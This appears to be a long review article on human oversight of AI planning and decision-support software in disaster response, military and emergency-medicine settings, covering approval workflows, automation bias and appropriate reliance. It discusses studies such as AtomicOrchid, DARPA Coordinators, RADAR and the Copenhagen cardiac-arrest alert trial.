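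Moran and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how reliable an instruction seems to the people who receive it, not only on whether it is correct. Their evidence explains how players reasoned but includes no compliance rate to compare with the AtomicOrchid figures. Players in Cargo also had good reason to be suspicious, because the game included hidden traps, whereas a firefighter is unlikely to think that headquarters is trying to trick her. The other difficulties seem more likely to occur in real emergencies, and two of them, distance and the wish to stay together, appeared again in AtomicOrchid. An ignored call in Cargo could mean that the player disagreed, had not heard it or was busy running away, and the program treated all three as disobedience.

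### Tablets against radios

DARPA's Coordinators program had already run a more demanding comparison. The University of Southern California's engineering school announced that its system had done very well in a second round of tests and that field exercises would come next (*ISI Software to Blow Away the Fog of War Excels in Trials*, USC Viterbi, 2007). *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains* (Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) reports how the system performed outside the simulator.

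Two teams, each with eight people in the field and two at a command base, competed in a simulated disaster. One team had only radios, while the other also had rugged tablets that ran the software. Teams scored points by taking casualties to a hospital or clinic and by repairing gas, water and power supplies. Loading a critically injured person took two people. Someone who surveyed a site might find casualties, but might also be declared injured or lose the use of a vehicle. Often only the person on the spot could see what had happened. An independent group chose the scenarios and gave both teams the details one day in advance.

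In the first field exercises, in Rome, New York, the team that used the system lost two of the three scenarios to the team with radios, although the system had beaten two rival designs by wide margins in simulation. Users could then give the software only a list of sites for the whole team to visit in order. Maheswaran and colleagues noticed that the radio team made much more sophisticated plans but carried them out less efficiently.

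They therefore let users set the strategy in more detail, by dividing the team into groups, giving each group a sequence of tasks, and limiting what it did at each site. For example, a medic and a surveyor could each rescue two critically injured people before turning to anyone else. Two repair specialists could fix everything except the water supply, then switch to casualties when less than ten minutes remained. The software assigned jobs within those limits and released people for their next task when nobody needed their skills. In the next exercises, in Herndon, Virginia, the team using this version on tablets outscored the radio team.

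A second research group in the program reached a similar conclusion with a different design. In *Distributed Scheduling Agents for Disaster Response*, Barbulescu, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) gave each person a separate scheduling program that had information about only part of the problem. They found that good results in the field exercise depended heavily on strong strategic guidance at the start.

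It is less clear how much the software's planning contributed at Herndon. Maheswaran and colleagues re-ran the scenarios in simulation with a cruder version that chose repairs at random and prioritized rescues by the earliest deadline that someone could still meet. The full version scored 5.8, 8.4 and 24.8 percent higher than the cruder one in the three scenarios. But in the first two, the cruder version also outscored the radio team, so most of the tablet team's lead there must have come from something else, such as a better strategy or the information shared through the tablets. Testing a third team with tablets but no planner could have separated these explanations.

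In the Coordinators exercises, people decided in advance which sites and casualties mattered most, and the software handled the details. AtomicOrchid's planner chose every target and every team, and HQ could only send messages afterwards. The Coordinators arrangement is closer to the way a commander sets the aim and leaves the means to others, but users had no quick way to change their strategy once the exercise had begun. This is a serious weakness because a strategy written the day before could be useless within minutes of a real incident starting, and Maheswaran and colleagues list it as a problem still to solve.

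### Professional crews

Ramchurn and colleagues accept that volunteers on a campus only approximate emergency responders. They intended to test their planner next with experienced responders from Rescue Global, a disaster-response organization, during a multinational exercise called Angel Thunder.

Professional crews could be more or less willing than students to follow the software's instructions. They are used to taking orders, which should make them more compliant. But they also train in fixed teams and rely on their partners for safety, so they might resist an instruction to join a stranger more than the students did, who had known each other for half an hour.

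In DARPA's more recent Triage Challenge, drones and ground robots go ahead of the human responders to find casualties, assess their vital signs and send back their findings, according to eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*. The robots give responders information rather than instructions, so a success there would not show whether a medic will leave her partner on a planner's instruction.

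## Trials in which headquarters approves or edits the plan

In the earlier trials, HQ could oppose an instruction only by text message. Fischer and colleagues then rebuilt AtomicOrchid so that players received no instruction until someone at HQ had approved it. They ran two sessions with two coordinators at HQ. One watched the players and the cloud, and the other managed the plan on a new screen.

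This second coordinator decided when the planner should make a new plan. The planner's proposals appeared in a list of pending assignments, and the coordinator could change them by dragging players and targets into new combinations. The screen allowed only valid combinations, so the coordinator couldn't send two medics to collect fuel. The coordinator approved the whole list with one button. Afterwards, the coordinator could stop an assignment, or tick a "keep" box to make the planner leave it unchanged in the next plan. Each assignment had its own message channel to the two players, and their phones now showed the task on a map.

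Players still had accept and reject buttons, but players who pressed reject were now asking HQ to change the assignment. HQ could insist, so it now made the final decision instead of the players.

### From 45 proposals to 28 rescues

The planner proposed 45 assignments over the two sessions. HQ approved 34 without changes and added five of its own, so it sent 39. Both players accepted 30 of these, one was refused, and eight did not get a response from both players. Players completed 28 assignments, each rescuing one target. HQ cancelled five assignments and overrode another five. The cancellations, overrides and refusal would account for all 11 uncompleted assignments if none of them overlap.

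Refusals fell from 11 in the on-the-loop sessions to one, probably in part because HQ could wait for a team to finish before giving it a new task. In a typical case, the coordinators agreed on a pair's next target while the pair was still carrying the previous one. Twelve seconds after the drop-off, HQ asked for a plan. The planner proposed the same target four seconds later, and HQ approved it after another two. The exchange took 18 seconds, compared with seven in a similar case where the planner instructed the players directly.

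HQ sent about one assignment every 90 seconds on average, which was manageable with only a few pairs in the field. HQ still sometimes approved plans quickly and without discussion, which let through unnecessary changes of partner. Fischer and colleagues link this to automation bias, the tendency to follow software advice even when other available information shows that it is wrong.

### A successful edit and a harmful one

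About four minutes into one session, a coordinator requested a plan and saw that it would send two players, CE and KH, to target 06. They were already walking to target 03, but the planner treated them as free because they had not both pressed accept. The coordinator ticked "keep" for their current task, then requested and approved another plan. The correction took 24 seconds, and the pair carried on, unaware of the change. In the on-the-loop version, the instruction to switch targets would have gone straight to their phones, and players in that version had followed only 22 percent of such instructions.

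The coordinator supplied one fact that the planner lacked and left the rest of the planning to the software. Better software might not have needed the correction, since the players' positions already showed where they were heading.

The other edit came at the start of a session, while all the players were waiting in the drop-off zone. The planner proposed four assignments. The coordinator called the plan "stupid" and spent half a minute switching three of them to targets very close to the cloud, explaining that "we should get the far ones first". This was reasonable, because those targets might soon be out of reach. But two players died in the game while trying to rescue a target from the cloud. Two assignments were cancelled, and only one of the three that the coordinator had changed succeeded.

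The planner's assignments accounted for the health players would lose along the way. When the coordinator chose new targets, the screen checked that the players had the right roles but did not warn of the danger. Nobody can know how the original plan would have turned out, but no player died in the two sessions in which the planner gave instructions directly.

Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could comment on an edited plan or simulate its likely results before HQ approves it. A forecast that two players would probably run out of health might have stopped HQ from approving this edit, though everyone would have had to wait a few more seconds. Ramchurn and colleagues also warn that unchecked freedom to request plans could lead to poor performance.

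### Comparison with direct instruction

HQ approval looks much better when the measure is what happened to each instruction, but the share of targets rescued was almost the same.

| | Planner instructs players | HQ approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by both players | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

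Fischer and colleagues report a 42 percent completion rate for direct instruction, though 21 out of 51 is closer to 41 percent. They report that 71.8 percent of targets were rescued, compared with 70 percent with HQ approval.

The completion rates differ partly because replaced instructions count as failures, and the planner often replaced an assignment before anyone could finish it when it instructed players directly. AW, the player who received five instructions in two minutes, could have completed at most one in that time, so at least four counted as failures. A replaced instruction did not necessarily mean one fewer rescue, because the same players could still save a different target.

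With HQ approval, coordinators removed many unsuitable proposals before they could count as failures. If the 11 proposals that HQ did not approve unchanged are included, the planner and HQ created 50 assignments, and players completed 56 percent of them. The lead over direct instruction then shrinks from 31 percentage points to 15, which would not be statistically significant even if every assignment were independent. But this calculation leaves out the benefit of sparing players bad instructions. Players received about 1.4 instructions per completed task with HQ approval and 2.4 without it, so they had fewer pointless changes to discuss.

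The rescue counts are also inconclusive. Players saved 28 of 40 targets with HQ approval and 23 of 32 without it, and having more targets on a site of the same size would usually mean shorter walks.

Fischer and colleagues report that the differences in acceptance and completion are both statistically significant, with p = 0.003. Their test treats the 90 assignments as independent, but these came from only four sessions. Assignments within a session share the same players and coordinators, and one assignment often determines the next. A standard correction divides the test statistic by the square root of the design effect:

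$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the average number of assignments per session, 22.5, and $\rho$ is the correlation between assignments in the same session. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the test statistic from 3.04 to about 1.7 and raise p to about 0.09. Comparing whole sessions gives even weaker evidence, because both sessions with HQ approval would do better than both of the others one time in six if the arrangement made no difference.

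Besides changing the approval step, the researchers added a second coordinator and the task map on players' phones, which seems to have greatly reduced confusion about where to go and with whom. Some of the rise in acceptance may therefore come from clearer instructions. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the interface and differences between groups may confound the comparison, and they rely mainly on the recordings, which show convincingly that a coordinator can prevent a needless interruption. To measure the effect of approval itself, researchers would need to run many more sessions with the same phones, staff and targets in both arrangements.

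### Telling the planner what it is missing

A commander can also correct a plan by giving the planner a rule and letting it find a new solution. The "keep" box is a simple example. *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (Singh, Miller and Reid, 2021) tested a more general version with 24 people, who supervised simulated drones on surveillance missions.

In each of six tasks, participants saw a plan and then received news that the planner could not take into account. For example, fog covered part of the map, but the planner's model had no concept of fog. Participants wrote a better plan by hand and described in ordinary language what they would tell the planner. The researchers translated these descriptions into linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order and timing of events. A rule against taking photographs in cell (4,2), for instance, could be written as

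$$\Box\,\neg(\text{in cell }(4,2) \wedge \text{taking photograph})$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". The planner then produced a new plan that tried to follow the rules. Singh and colleagues scored each plan with a fuller model that included the news. It gave 20 points for each goal achieved, gave 10 for doing things in a preferred order, and subtracted one for each action.

| News | Original plan | With participants' rules | Best possible | Share of possible gain |
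|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog over part of the area | 72 | 80.9 | 83 | 81% |
| One target friendly, one armed with missiles | 65 | 70.7 | 87 | 26% |
| Headwind slowing a drone | 76 | 85.8 | 92 | 61% |
| One drone out of service, one target friendly | 63 | 67.3 | 68 | 86% |
| Two drones low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 70 | 34% |
| Uncertain location of supplies | 70 | 76.9 | 80 | 69% |

The rules raised the expected score by 10.2 percent on average, which left it 8.2 percent below the best possible. They failed to improve the plan in only nine of 144 cases and made it worse in one, where the participant had misunderstood the news. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows that participants did very well with a plain fact such as fog or a missing drone. They gained much less when they had to weigh the chance of losing a drone to missiles or an empty tank. Participants could not have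 calculated the best trade-off because Singh and colleagues did not give them the full scoring model.

Rules sometimes worked better than detailed orders. In the fog task, many people's own plans sent a drone on a longer route than necessary. When they only told the planner where not to take the photograph, it found a shorter route. In the missile task, the plans people wrote themselves scored higher on average (73.8) than the planner's interpretation of their rules (70.7). Participants never saw the new plans, so they could not notice when a rule had not worked as they intended.

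The AtomicOrchid coordinator who sent players towards the cloud gave the planner a list of targets. A rule to collect distant targets first while keeping everyone above a minimum health score would have set the same priority but allowed the planner to reject a deadly route. However, writing such a rule takes longer than dragging a target across a screen, and the planner would need to support rules of this kind.

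Participants also had no time limit, unlike commanders in an emergency, and the researchers needed about half an hour to translate one person's answers for all six tasks. A language model might now do the translation, as in the drone trial by Ji, Hu and colleagues, but the planner can also be slow. In the headwind task, it took 0.24 seconds to produce the original plan and more than five minutes on average to produce one that followed the rules. Singh and colleagues attribute the delay to the particular planning program they used. They also told participants exactly what had changed, so the results provide little evidence about whether a busy commander would notice the change unaided.

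### Editing a plan that was already good

Most comparisons test whether software helps human planners. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, posted in 2016, describes a test of CADET, an older army planning program. Nine judges who did not know how the plans were made gave similar grades to CADET's plans, which took about 20 minutes, and staff plans, which took about 16 person-hours. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, had 40 people allocate simulated drones. Those who shared the work with a planning agent had a lower workload and replanned better than those who did everything by hand. In *EpiPlanAgent* (2025), public health staff using a language-model assistant wrote epidemic response plans in 61.8 percent less time than manual planning took. Their plans scored 82.4 percent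 for completeness, compared with 68.7 percent for manual plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined what human editing adds to software by comparing edited plans with unedited ones. In the study, 248 people used a language model that handled simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the model's plan, and others had to use it as it was. Three of the six plans were correct and three contained flaws. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5.

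Editing lowered the average ratings of all three correct plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It improved only one of the flawed plans, from 2 to about 2.35. That plan had combined two currency transactions in one step, so the software carried out only one of them. Editing made no significant difference to the second flawed plan and made the third slightly worse. It also increased participants' mental load.

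People edited badly because they could not tell which plans needed changes. In every group, at least 73 percent of participants wrongly trusted the flawed plans or failed to judge them correctly, and 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan. Edits improved one flawed plan by about 0.35 points on average but worsened the correct plans by about 0.37. At those rates, letting everyone edit would help only if slightly more than half of all plans had a flaw that people could fix.

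These participants were online workers, and a trained officer should be better at finding mistakes in a rescue plan. The language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is also long out of date. But when a planner produces mostly good plans, reviewers have more chances to make a good plan worse. People may also enjoy having a say regardless of the result. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 spreadsheet users had a better opinion of working with an AI assistant when they could plan the task with it first.

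He and colleagues found a clearer benefit from checking the work as it happened. In a travel task, the plan was correct, but the software often chose an unsuitable itinerary when carrying it out. It succeeded about 5 percent of the time on its own and about 22 percent of the time when people could check and correct each step. A headquarters that approves a sound plan and then stops watching could miss the same kind of mistake.

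In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH 3, professional operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with software that proposed courses of action for simulated battles. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. The published results compare the best software with typical human performance, and they don't show how well the plans worked after operators changed them.

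One operator in DASH 3 described some of the software's plans as "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. This is compatible with the 97 percent figure, because a viable plan can still be improved. So operators would want to edit many plans that already worked, and the results from *Plan-Then-Execute* are a reason to compare each edited version with the original before sending it.

### Software that checks the commander's plan

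In another arrangement, the commander writes the plan and the software looks for problems. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) presents one such system, RADAR, and demonstrates it on an imaginary fire in Tempe, Arizona.

RADAR works backwards from the goal to find landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. For example, any plan to put out a small fire needs either large or small fire engines to be available. If the current resources can't meet a landmark, RADAR warns the commander or suggests what to request. In the demonstration, a commander tries to send large engines that the station doesn't have. RADAR blocks the order, the commander requests more engines, and the plan can go ahead. When the fire is larger, RADAR also warns that the commander needs more rescuers.

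This method finds plans that cannot work, but it may miss plans that are feasible but dangerous. It would probably have allowed the AtomicOrchid coordinator's edit, because the players could reach the targets and one of the three assignments succeeded. Catching that mistake would have required simulating how much health the players were likely to lose.

Vadlamudi and colleagues surveyed seven people about RADAR. All seven found its alerts relevant, and six felt in control of the decision. Four wanted an alert to stop a faulty plan from going out, while three wanted a warning they could ignore. The survey was too small to settle the question, and it asked for opinions without measuring whether the plans improved. Blocking a plan makes sense when it calls for an engine that does not exist, but it is riskier when the software's records are wrong. A commander who knows that a neighbouring town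 has just lent an engine could not send it until someone updated the system.

In *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues later set out to measure which kinds of support save time and improve plans. They chose an artificial planning problem with time pressure because people with the relevant expertise were easy to find, so the participants were not fire commanders.

A later version, *RADAR-X* (2020), lets the commander respond to a suggested plan by entering some of the actions she would have preferred and asking for an explanation or a revised plan that takes them into account. A coordinator who thinks a plan is stupid could use this to find out why the software avoided the distant targets before replacing the plan.

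The explanation can also reveal a mistake in the software. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives an example in which RADAR's plan calls for alerting the fire chiefs before sending large engines and rescuers. The commander thinks neither alert is necessary and asks for an explanation. After seeing the rules behind the plan, she accepts that she may need to alert a chief before sending rescuers, but rejects the rule for large engines. RADAR changes its model and produces a new plan. It cannot independently check her correction, so if she is wrong about the engines, the new plan will be wrong too.

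## Experiments and surveys on trust in software advice

A commander who can correct a planner has to know when to do so. Most experiments on this skill took place outside emergency command and tested students, soldiers, medics and dispatchers, who could accept or reject the advice they received.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's advice. An officer may follow a planner she distrusts because she has no time to make her own plan, or overrule one she trusts because she trusts herself more. Questionnaires about trust are therefore poor predictors of whether officers will follow a plan.

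*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice, 20 of them with novices. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Good results alone don't prove that reliance is appropriate, because someone who accepts every plan from a planner that is right 90 percent of the time will be right 90 percent of the time without checking anything.

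As *Plan-Then-Execute* showed with edited plans, checking can even make results worse. Suppose that a planner is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and that a reviewer overrides a share $c$ of its wrong plans and a share $w$ of its right ones. If overriding a wrong plan always produces a good decision and overriding a right one always produces a bad one, the review changes the share of good decisions by

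$$e\,c - (1-e)\,w$$

When a tenth of the planner's plans are bad ($e = 0.1$), a reviewer who catches half the errors and rejects a tenth of the good plans lowers the share of good decisions by four percentage points. To break even, she would have to reject bad plans nine times as readily as good ones. But if following a bad plan does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, review helps whenever she rejects bad plans more readily than good ones. Sending a pair into a radioactive cloud may well be nine times worse than sending them on a longer walk, so review makes more sense for some of a planner's decisions than for others.

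### A robot guide in a mock fire

Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) tested whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. According to GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot as it led 42 volunteers, one at a time, to a conference room. With some, it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. With others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

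In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier. If one person in nine would normally refuse, all 26 would follow only about 5 percent of the time. The researchers had expected the mistakes to make people less willing to follow, as they had in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency. In further tests, volunteers began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

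Only the dark-room result is clear evidence of over-reliance, because the back exit was a real way out and the smoke gave people some reason to avoid the hallway. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the volunteers also may not have felt in danger, or may have followed the robot to be polite or because they thought the experiment required it.

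Robinette's participants were also alone, with no training and no task of their own. The AtomicOrchid players, who had partners and targets, did not follow about two in five of their planner's instructions. Robinette's result probably applies more to members of the public being guided out of a building by software than to a commander who already has a plan.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers

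A trial in Copenhagen came much closer to real emergency work. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program that monitored emergency calls and estimated every second, from the conversation so far, the probability of a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the program randomly either showed the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, an alert on their main screen or hid it. The researchers then checked a national register to see which patients had really had an arrest.

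| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the program flagged 85.0 percent of the confirmed cardiac arrests in the 169,049 calls it processed, while dispatchers recognized 77.5 percent.

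The trial could not have shown a large gain in recognition, because dispatchers recognized 90.5 percent of the flagged arrests without seeing an alert. Even perfect compliance would have added only 9.5 percentage points, and Blomberg and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of ten. A standard calculation puts the true effect between a loss of about two points and a gain of about seven, so the alerts may have helped a little.

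The timing is stronger evidence that dispatchers paid the alerts little attention, because they had room to improve their speed. On average, they recognized an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared. When the alert was hidden, they took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared.

Dispatchers had reason to discount the alerts, since 82 percent were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a case-based study of medical AI, notes that the program also did not explain its predictions. Dispatchers therefore could not tell whether an alert was based on a caller's description of strange breathing or on a chance combination of words.

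If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognized. Ambulance dispatches with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7 percent. An ambulance service can decide in advance whether this is worthwhile, but the trial left each dispatcher to decide during the call whether to follow an alert, which meant sending an ambulance and a physician at once. Better detection had little effect partly because nobody had decided how much weight dispatchers should give an alert.

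The trial also does not show whether dispatchers become less careful when the program gives no alert, because it randomized only calls that the program had flagged. The program missed 15 percent of cardiac arrests. A planning agent could mislead officers in the same way if they took the absence of a warning as a sign that a route was safe.

### Soldiers and officer cadets

Military experiments have looked at both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software even when its advice is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an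 AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues also report lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

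The cadets had learned about AI and military decisions at the academy, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of that training. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the military (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

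Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice, at rates of about 45 percent, far more often than they followed bad advice. This figure is probably misleading. The cadets had 516 easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was presumably right in about half of them, so the 229 cases counted as aversion would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The measure counts everyone who did not switch answers, and many of these cadets had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

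A survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries suggests that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on it. The estimated chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20 percent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those in the middle, and 16 percent among those with the most. A short introduction to an AI planner might therefore make officers less critical of it, though the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and experience and did not train anyone.

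Other soldiers clearly preferred human advice. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky summarizes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, and the gap was widest when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

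Researchers at the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations, recorded what they did, and concluded that people who receive information from an AI may not take it into account at all.

These results apply only partly to rescue work. An officer who doubts a strike can usually keep the civilians alive by not ordering it, but rejecting a rescue plan may leave a casualty waiting while the cloud approaches, so caution favours rejection less clearly.

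### Delegating triage

DARPA's In the Moment program tried to build software that makes triage decisions the way a particular medic would. The agency wanted a numerical score for how closely the software matched a trusted human, as a basis for appropriate trust (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff, most of them apparently combat medics. The researchers first measured each person's priorities in difficult cases, such as how far they would favour members of their own unit, protect their own safety, or keep looking for more casualties instead of treating those already found. Participants then saw decisions from programs that matched their priorities closely, poorly or not at all by design, and rated their trust in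 each program.

A closer match went with higher trust, but the correlation was about 0.22, so it accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in the ratings. Matching had more influence on choices. When participants had to delegate to either a matched program or a standard one, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. That result doesn't show how often they would have delegated if they could have kept the decision themselves.

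Matching a program to its user's values can also lead the user to trust it too much. A medic who too readily favours her own unit would get a program that does the same, and she would probably find its decisions sensible. The program could save her time, but it would be unlikely to catch her mistakes. DARPA chose cases with several defensible answers, where matching the medic's values makes most sense. A planner that sends crews into a hazard zone also makes factual predictions, which can be wrong even when the commander agrees with them.

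Dstl, the British defence laboratory, ran a related trial with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that participants learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. This separates their opinion of the decisions from their opinion of software, which is useful given the Israeli preference for human sources. But a medic who delegates to someone she believes is a colleague might not delegate to a program. The researchers were still analysing the results when the article was published.

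### Explanations and confidence labels

Developers often try to improve reliance by showing why the software recommends something or how confident it is. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, such changes to the software or the task improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Explanations can persuade people without helping them judge the advice. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies from hospital emergency departments and warns that an explanation that fits a clinician's intuition can raise her confidence whether or not the prediction is right. Many explanation methods only estimate which inputs changed the result, so the clinician sees a plausible account of the output instead of the calculation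 behind it. One of the studies, covering 12 departments, found that less experienced clinicians had more trouble interpreting what the software showed them.

Participants in the Israeli experiments no longer preferred human sources when they received more detail about the basis for a recommendation. *Black Box Warfare* presents this as more thoughtful evaluation. But greater willingness to approve software recommendations is an improvement only if people approve sound ones more readily than unsound ones, and the difference in approval rates between human and software sources does not measure that.

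In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), some participants could inspect a graph alongside the AI's response. These participants were more willing to delegate, but the graph had no reliable effect on mismatches between trust and delegation, such as delegating fully to a system they did not trust. The estimate was imprecise, with a range from about half to three times the odds of a mismatch without the graph.

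The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was labeled as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was labeled as still being tested. Members of the public in the matched sample responded almost the same way to both labels. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, because the researchers varied the two independently. Paying attention to such labels helps only if they indicate how reliable the advice is. A planner tested on campus lawns could truthfully be labeled "extensively tested" and still be unreliable in a flooded town.

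For AtomicOrchid, a useful explanation would give the officer something she could check. "This route assumes the north gate is open" would help more than "Target 06 is best," because she could ask about the gate over the radio and catch an error without understanding the planner's calculations.

### What people say they want

Surveys usually find that people support AI that advises while a human decides. For *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (2026), Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues asked members of the German public about software for doctors who guide ambulance crews by video link. The software would suggest diagnoses, treatments and hospitals. On a scale from 1 to 4, average acceptance was 2.90. Men were slightly more favourable than women (3.02 versus 2.82), and people who had experienced emergency care gave about the same answers as those who had not.

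The researchers told all participants that the doctor would make every decision and remain responsible, so the survey measures acceptance of that arrangement, not of software with more authority. The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through a popular science magazine, and most had a university degree or a high school diploma. The analysis covered 497 people after exclusions, which included 15 people with extreme acceptance scores. Those 15 presumably rejected the system strongly, since the highest possible score remained in the data. The researchers collected the data in 2023.

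Several respondents liked the idea of the doctor and the AI checking each other, which one called a "four-eyes principle". But a second check catches more errors only if the person in charge takes it seriously, and in Copenhagen, dispatchers still missed 22 cardiac arrests with an alert on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues cite a review that found the same pattern among clinicians, who describe decision software as useful but seldom use it.

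Opinion and behaviour also differed at West Point. Members of the public were more likely to agree than disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, by 26.6 percentage points, while cadets were more likely to disagree, by 6.9 points. Yet each group changed its answers almost as often after human advice as after AI advice. The rates were 11.1 and 12.1 percent for the public, and 6.1 and 6.5 percent for the cadets. A fire service that surveyed its officers before buying a planner would learn whether they would welcome it, but very little about how often they would overrule it.

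Observing professionals at work avoids this problem, though it takes longer. For *Toward Agent-Supported Situational Awareness in Disaster Response*, Pantidi, Moran and Rodden watched an urban search-and-rescue exercise and a series of assessments for fire commanders. They found that the command support officer already does much of what designers want from an AI assistant, though they did not test any AI. This officer passes on new information, reminds the commander of actions that are due, and questions sector commanders when something is unclear. Responders at the exercise had too much information and struggled to track who was accountable for it. Software that adds more recommendations could make both problems worse.

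### Approval under time pressure

An approval is a real check only if the officer has time to find an error and would act on it. Power-grid operators have a useful way to calculate that time. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time the action needs. Suppose a cloud will reach a casualty in eight minutes, and a pair of responders needs six minutes to reach them and carry them out. HQ then has two minutes to decide. If the planner takes 30 seconds and the pair needs another 30 seconds to read and understand the message, one minute is left for the review. That is long enough to look at a map, but perhaps not to contact a sector commander who knows whether the road is open.

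Having to judge AI advice may also make people more willing to delegate to AI. Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, showed images with AI-generated labels to 192 people, 43 of whom were students at a graduate school for military officers. One group had to agree or disagree with each label, while the other only acknowledged it. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to delegate the task to AI in future. Those who had judged the labels were consistently more willing to delegate, although only 48 percent of the labels were right and participants had not been told this.

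Humr and Canan tested whether the judgement merely recorded an opinion that people already held. If it did, the probability of delegating, $D$, in the group that made no judgement should equal the total from the group that agreed ($A$) or disagreed ($\bar{A}$):

$$P(D) = P(A)\,P(D \mid A) + P(\bar{A})\,P(D \mid \bar{A})$$

In most versions of the experiment the two sides differed, which suggests that making the judgement changed the later answer. Humr and Canan model this with quantum probability theory, but the practical concern doesn't depend on their model. An officer who approves one plan after another might become more willing to let the planner act alone, even if the plans don't justify it. The evidence is limited to ratings of a hypothetical decision about images.

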